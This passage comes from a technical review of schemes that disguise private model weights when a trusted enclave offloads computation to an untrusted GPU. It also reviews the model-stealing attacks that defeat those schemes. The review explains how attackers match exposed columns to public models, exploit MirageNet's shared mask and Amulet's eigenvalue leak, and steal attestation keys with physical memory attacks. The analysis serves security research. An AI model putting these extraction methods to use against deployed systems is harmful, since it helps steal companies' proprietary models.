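On average, the attacker recovered between 96% and 98% of the gap, depending on the design. His surrogate was never more than three percentage points below the white-box baseline. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between designs mean little.

Some black-box baselines again look too low. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51% on film reviews, where guessing would score about 50%, despite having several hundred labels.

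Zhou and colleagues also checked each stage of the attack separately, using BERT-Base with all four changes. In three runs, the attacker matched all the columns correctly, reconstructed the low-rank mask almost perfectly and found about 99% of the weights altered by the sparse mask, so the final training had little left to correct.

An attacker who trained directly from the disguised weights averaged about 40%, well below the black-box baseline. The ArrowMatch experiments had a similar result.

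### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme, which mixes columns in pairs. For private columns w₁ and w₂, the GPU might hold w₁ + 3w₂ and 2w₁ + 7w₂. Neither mixed column has to point in the direction of a private column. The enclave can still separate the outputs with little computation, since seven times the first output minus three times the second gives the output for w₁.

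The scheme mixes the rows as well. The enclave multiplies the input X by a secret table M_X, and the GPU holds

M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W

The M_X in the input cancels the M_X⁻¹ in the weights. The enclave then removes the masks and undoes M_W. Both secret tables are nearly all zeros, so they add little computation.

Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 62.2% accuracy over nine combinations of model and task, or 1.00 times the black-box baseline. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, the attacker still gained almost 16 points over the baseline. In the lowest result, the attacker would have reached higher accuracy without using the exposed weights.

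Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they say they do not claim general security for it. An adapted attack seems possible. If the scheme mixed only columns, the attacker could compare each exposed column with every pair of public columns, or 294,528 pairs in a layer with 768 columns. Mixing the rows as well prevents this simple search, but each mixture in the tested version involves only two rows, so a better search might succeed.

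GroupCover mixes more columns at a time, but it forms its groups by the distances between weight vectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that the public model could therefore help an attacker guess the groups.

The new scheme is about as fast as ArrowCloak. In a prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU worked for only about 5 milliseconds of that. Most of the time went on moving data and correcting the results in the enclave, which ran Python code. Zhou and colleagues did not time the same block running entirely in the enclave, so it is unclear how much time the scheme saves.

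### MirageNet and its shared mask

*MirageNet* protects only convolutional layers. The company generates a few random filters, forms a secret combination of them and subtracts it from every private filter. The GPU receives the altered filters, the random ones and some decoys. The company also shuffles the filters and the channels within them. The enclave holds the secret combination, so it can add the missing part back to each output.

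In tests on four image networks, the attacker reached 0.56 times the black-box accuracy against MirageNet, compared with 1.14 times against GroupCover and 2.60 times with no protection. The attacks included matching filters by direction, using statistics to look for decoys, and training on up to 10% of the original data. MirageNet processed about 71% as many images per second as a baseline that used the enclave and GPU without the disguise, while GroupCover processed 56% as many.

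A result of 0.56 is more a reason to doubt the attack than evidence of strong protection, because an attacker who ignored the exposed weights would score 1.00. *MirageNet* also reports that disguising a quarter to a third of the layers is usually enough to bring the attacker close to guessing. This is hard to believe, because attackers in the 2023 benchmark rebuilt models even when fewer layers were exposed. The paper also looks unfinished, since its abstract has a placeholder where the saving in overhead should be.

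More specifically, the published algorithm is weak because it subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer. If the private filters are (0.10, −0.20) and (0.05, 0.15) and the combination is (6, −9), the GPU holds (−5.90, 8.80) and (−5.95, 9.15). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.05, −0.35), which is also the difference between the private filters. Shuffling the channels rearranges the numbers in that difference but doesn't change its length. An attacker could therefore compare distances between exposed filters with distances between public ones. *MirageNet* reports no such test.

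### Amulet's proof of zero leakage

*Amulet* keeps the data disguised as a mixture of numbers from one layer to the next. This makes the non-linear steps difficult, because applying ReLU to a mixture gives the wrong answer. The GPU therefore turns the mixture into a shuffled list of the real values, each multiplied by random positive numbers. ReLU works correctly on this list, and the GPU then turns the list back into a mixture.

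*Amulet* took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, and ran eight to nine times as fast as a model held entirely in the enclave. Those times don't include preparing fresh masks for each input, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet18 and about 0.7 seconds for BERT-Base. Storage for ResNet-152 grew from 223 MB to 677 MB. The accuracy of the tested classifiers didn't change.

*Amulet* includes a proof that the attacker learns nothing about the weights from what the GPU holds, but the proof has the same gap as ShadowNet's. It relies on the argument that any private table could have produced the exposed one under some choice of secrets. That doesn't make all private tables equally likely, especially to an attacker who has the public model.

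The published formulas also directly contradict the proof's claim that the GPU gets no information about the values entering a ReLU. Multiplying those values by positive factors and shuffling them doesn't change their signs, so the disguised values on the GPU still reveal what share of the originals is negative.

The attention layers leak information about the weights themselves. *Amulet* exposes the value and output weights, W_v and W_o, as

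N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN

where N and S are secret tables (this S is unrelated to the sparse mask). An attacker can multiply the two together. S cancels, leaving N⁻¹W_vW_oN, which has the same eigenvalues as the private product W_vW_o, whatever N is. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a table stretches certain directions. They don't give the attacker the weights, but they do tell him something about them, and the public model might help him go further.

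The security tests in *Amulet* compare the statistical distributions of the disguised and original weights, which look very different. They don't include a model-stealing attack.

### MOSAIC and deliberate noise

MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released in July 2026, also relies on LWE and on a related problem called learning parity with noise. According to a summary by zkSecurity, MOSAIC uses masked matrix multiplication to run models of around 70 billion weights.

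A mask based on LWE typically has a structured part, which the trusted processor can remove with little computation, and small random errors, which stay in the result. The errors make the structure hard to find, but they also make the model's answers slightly inaccurate.

According to zkSecurity's summary, MOSAIC's accuracy is close to that of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A commenter on the summary objects that the evidence comes from a single set of programming problems, HumanEval, and that errors could build up in long outputs. The concern is reasonable, but the commenter gives no measurements.

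MOSAIC also needs far more hardware than a phone or desktop PC has. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran MOSAIC's code on four H200 data-centre GPUs, one trusted and three untrusted. It needed three untrusted GPUs to hold the masked weights, which took up about 290 GB. The untrusted GPUs spent 479 milliseconds on each token, so MOSAIC could produce at most about two tokens a second. *Maverick*'s own system generated text 10 to 12 times as fast, but its times leave out mask preparation, and it offers different guarantees.

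Liu and colleagues discuss MOSAIC's criticism of ArrowCloak but do not attack MOSAIC. MOSAIC's security depends on whether its link to LWE avoids the faults they found in ArrowCloak's.

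## Which assumptions do these results depend on?

Most of the attacks need the public model the victim was built from, which attackers can usually get. Both the attacks and the defences assume that nobody can break into the enclave. That assumption has looked less safe since 2025, especially when the attacker owns the machine. They also assume that the app returns only labels, which doesn't hold for language models. Finally, they assume that the GPU is outside the protected area, though newer hardware is starting to bring it inside.

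### Finding the right public model

Wang, Dong and colleagues assume that victim models are fine-tuned from public ones, because few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Like Zhou and colleagues, they leave identifying the public model to existing fingerprinting techniques. The shapes of the exposed layers already rule out most candidates.

To choose among the remaining candidates, Liu and colleagues scored each one on the quality of its column matches. For each exposed column, the attacker takes the highest similarity to any column of the candidate model and subtracts the second highest. If the two highest similarities are 0.99 and 0.19, the column scores 0.80. The candidate's score is the average of these column scores.

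The rebuilt film-review classifier was only 51.83% accurate, about the same as guessing, when the attacker used a separately trained GPT-2 instead of the one the victim came from. The attacker can detect this mistake before trying to use the model, because the wrong GPT-2 scored 0.009 and the right one scored 0.805. But the test compared only these two unrelated models, so it doesn't show whether the score can separate two versions of the same model.

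The attacker may not need the exact public model that the company started from. In the measurements by Wang, Dong and colleagues, the average cosine distance between a private column and its public original was 0.0006, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next-closest public column was about 78 degrees away. If the company started from a public chat model and the attacker has only the base model it was made from, two rounds of training separate his columns from the private ones. If each round turned the columns by 2 degrees, the total would be at most 4 degrees, and matching should still work easily. Using the base model would make his estimates of the multipliers slightly worse, but he copies the private weights directly from the GPU. None of the studies tested this case, and the reasoning wouldn't apply if the public model's developer had trained the new version from scratch.

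### Victims trained far from their starting point

A company could try to defeat the matching by changing the weights more. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this would work, because they trained their victims with different learning rates. Their vision transformer for CIFAR-100 had an initial learning rate 50 times that of BERT, yet the attack matched nearly all of its columns. The rebuilt transformer agreed with its victim less often than the rebuilt BERT did, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the learning rate.

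TSQP, which uses special training, is a more direct test. Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the settings that moved the victim furthest from the public model without losing too much accuracy. The three weakest of their 60 attacks were all against TSQP, so the extra training helped. Even in those three, the attacker recovered 75% to 83% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines.

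These victims were trained fairly briefly, for example with three passes through the data for BERT and ten for the vision transformers. A company that continued training on billions of words might move the weights much further. The model could lose some of its general abilities, though with enough data the company could replace some of them. It is an open question how far the columns would turn under such training.

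### Models with no public ancestor

Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that simple disguises may be good enough for a model trained from scratch. They didn't test this, but the experiment with the wrong GPT-2 is a similar case. The attacker had a public model of the same shape as the victim, but not the one the victim was derived from, and could match almost none of the columns.

This result is encouraging for the company, but it covers an attacker who made no queries and saw only one disguised version of the weights. Collapse compares several versions and needs the public model only in its last stage. Without a public model, the attacker would still recover nearly correct private columns, but would not know their order or lengths. He might be able to work out the order from how consecutive layers fit together, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

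Designs that leave weights undisguised would gain less if the model had no public ancestor. Against DarkneTZ, for example, the attacker copies the exposed layers exactly and has to learn the last layer from labels, whether or not a public ancestor exists. Serdab would probably gain more, because the attacker would have to replace its hidden early layers with random weights instead of public ones.

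Private slices depend on a public model for a different reason. A company that trains its whole model itself has no public backbone to expose, so it would have to build its product around somebody else's model or publish part of its own.

### Apps that return only labels

Zhang and colleagues checked 24 Android apps by hand and found that all of them returned only labels and treated the confidence scores as intermediate results. The apps were the three most downloaded for each task, taken from Google Play and two Chinese app stores.

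The survey supports the assumption that such apps can work without revealing confidence scores, but it doesn't show that the scores would be hidden from an attacker. If an app calculates the scores in ordinary memory, the device's owner can read them even if the app displays only the top label. To keep them hidden, the enclave has to pick the label itself, which takes very little computation but has to be part of the design.

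The sample is also small and consists of popular apps with conventional tasks. Phones now run generative models too, and Huang and colleagues include generated content among the normal outputs of on-device AI. A language model used as a chatbot has to return the text it generates, so its output can't be restricted to a label.

Text can carry far more information than a label. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a 200-token answer could carry up to 3,400 bits, about twice the maximum for 500 CIFAR-10 labels. The actual amount is much lower because real text is predictable, but an attacker can also ask for explanations and worked solutions and train a surrogate model on them.

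Richer outputs would help an attacker against a fully hidden model as well as a partitioned one. This would raise the black-box baseline, so a partition might look better by comparison even though the company was losing more. The existing experiments give little evidence of how large this effect is, because most tests of disguised language models used classification tasks with two or three possible answers. The owner of a device can also make many more queries than the usual query budget allows, unless the enclave limits them.

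### Attacks on the enclave itself

Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat models. Wang, Dong and colleagues leave side channels to other defences. This is reasonable when the aim is to test a partition, but a real attacker can choose whichever route is easiest, including a side channel.

Zhou and colleagues cite several attacks that recover weights through hardware. DeepSteal infers the weights from errors it causes in nearby memory cells, and the Hermes attack reads the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. HyperTheft, from 2024, uses a ciphertext side channel. Some enclaves encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the value but can see when it recurs, which reveals something about the computation.

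In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on current server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a cheap device fitted between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can read an SGX enclave's data. WireTap records encrypted memory traffic and uses repetitions in it to recover the key that SGX uses to sign attestation statements. TEE.fail extends this kind of attack to newer memory and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

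Every design in this field depends on the attestation key staying secret. An attacker who steals it can forge the enclave's signed statement, ask the company for the model's decryption key, and decrypt everything, including the hidden slices of the model and the secrets used to disguise it. Hiding the whole model wouldn't prevent this.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection their enclave products offer. A cloud provider can keep attackers away from its machines by locking the server room, but a company that ships its model to customers can't, because the attacker already has the machine.

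The 2025 attacks don't transfer directly to phones, where the memory is soldered in place and often sits on top of the processor. They also targeted server chips, while Zhang et al. and Wang, Dong et al. measured speed on a desktop chip, the Intel Core i7-8700. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer desktop processors, so a company can no longer expect its customers to buy the kind of hardware used in those tests.

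### What a partial leak would reveal

Side channels often leak a little at a time, and here the designs differ. A disguise lets the enclave protect a large table of weights with a small secret, so a small leak can expose the whole table. For a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights, the enclave has to keep the following secret:

| Design | Secret for one exposed layer |
| --- | --- |
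| SOTER | One multiplier |
| TransLinkGuard | The order of 768 positions |
| ArrowCloak | About 3,000 numbers: the mask vector, two multipliers per column and the order |
| Whole layer in the enclave | All 589,824 weights |

An attacker who learned ArrowCloak's 3,000 numbers could calculate every private weight in the layer, whereas learning 3,000 weights of a fully shielded layer would reveal about 0.5% of it.

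Private slices are somewhere in between, because the attacker would have to extract the slices, which are small compared with the backbone but much larger than the secrets of a disguise. However, if the enclave generates its one-time masks from a short seed, an attacker who learned the seed could remove the masks from all the data passing to the GPU and then solve for the slices from outside the enclave.

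Several of the studies also assume that the attacker runs the GPU's share of the work correctly and only observes it, though a real attacker has no reason to do so. This assumption doesn't undermine the attack results, because the attacks succeed without tampering. But a defence that works only under this assumption is weaker than its test results suggest, so ArrowCloak includes the same check on the GPU's outputs as TEESlice.

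### Bringing the accelerator into the protected area

Partitioning would be mostly unnecessary if the enclave had its own fast processor. *ASGARD* provides such an enclave on existing Arm chips by running the model in a virtual machine that the device's operating system can't read, and giving that machine secure access to the chip's neural accelerator. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, enforces the separation.

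The design also groups the model's operations so that the device switches less often between the protected and ordinary sides. It was built for the RK3588S, a commercially available chip, without changing the chip maker's closed software. The reported slowdown is close to zero. If that holds on other devices, *ASGARD* offers full shielding at nearly the speed of an unprotected model, which none of the partitions achieves.

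The result comes from a single type of chip, though, and an app developer can't install a hypervisor on customers' phones, so the phone's maker would have to provide it. Security would then depend on the hypervisor and the software that starts it, instead of on a secret disguise.

Memory remains a problem for large models even with an accelerator. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for language models in TrustZone. Keeping the weights in protected memory takes up space that the phone could use for other things, while loading them only when the user asks a question delays the answer.

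### Confidential computing on server GPUs

Zhou and colleagues exclude the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell server GPUs from their threat model. This mode extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPU, so the server's owner can't read the weights in either place. The GPU works on undisguised weights, and the main extra work is encrypting data sent to and from it.

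*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the slowdown from confidential computing stayed below 7% for most language-model queries and was close to zero for larger models. A sliced ResNet18, by comparison, loses about four-fifths of its speed on an ordinary GPU.

Limited availability is the main obstacle to using confidential GPUs. Liu and colleagues describe mature support as largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips, and Saini and colleagues give limited availability as one reason why partitioning remains the usual approach. A bank that runs a supplier's model on its own servers could buy such a GPU, but gaming PCs and phones don't have one. The keys stolen in the TEE.fail attack also let the attackers undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

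### Android's enclave for on-device AI

Google announced AISeal, an enclave for Android, in October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a protected virtual machine, run by a hypervisor, that several AI services can share. It is meant to protect users' personal data even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. For example, an assistant could search a user's messages inside the enclave and release only the final answer.

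AISeal protects the user, whereas in model stealing the user is the attacker. A virtual machine that the operating system can't read could hide a model's weights as well as the user's messages. To protect a private model, though, Android would also have to support encrypted models and offer remote attestation to the models' owners. Ang and Jiang describe running models inside AISeal as a future integration with AICore, Android's service for built-in models. The announcement therefore doesn't show that another company can already ship a model to Android phones and keep it secret from the phones' owners.

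Partitioning is still needed where the main processor has an enclave but the accelerator doesn't, and the model is too slow or too large to run entirely in the enclave. Many existing phones and embedded devices are in this position. A company can also avoid the problem by keeping the model on its own servers, if customers don't need it on their devices.
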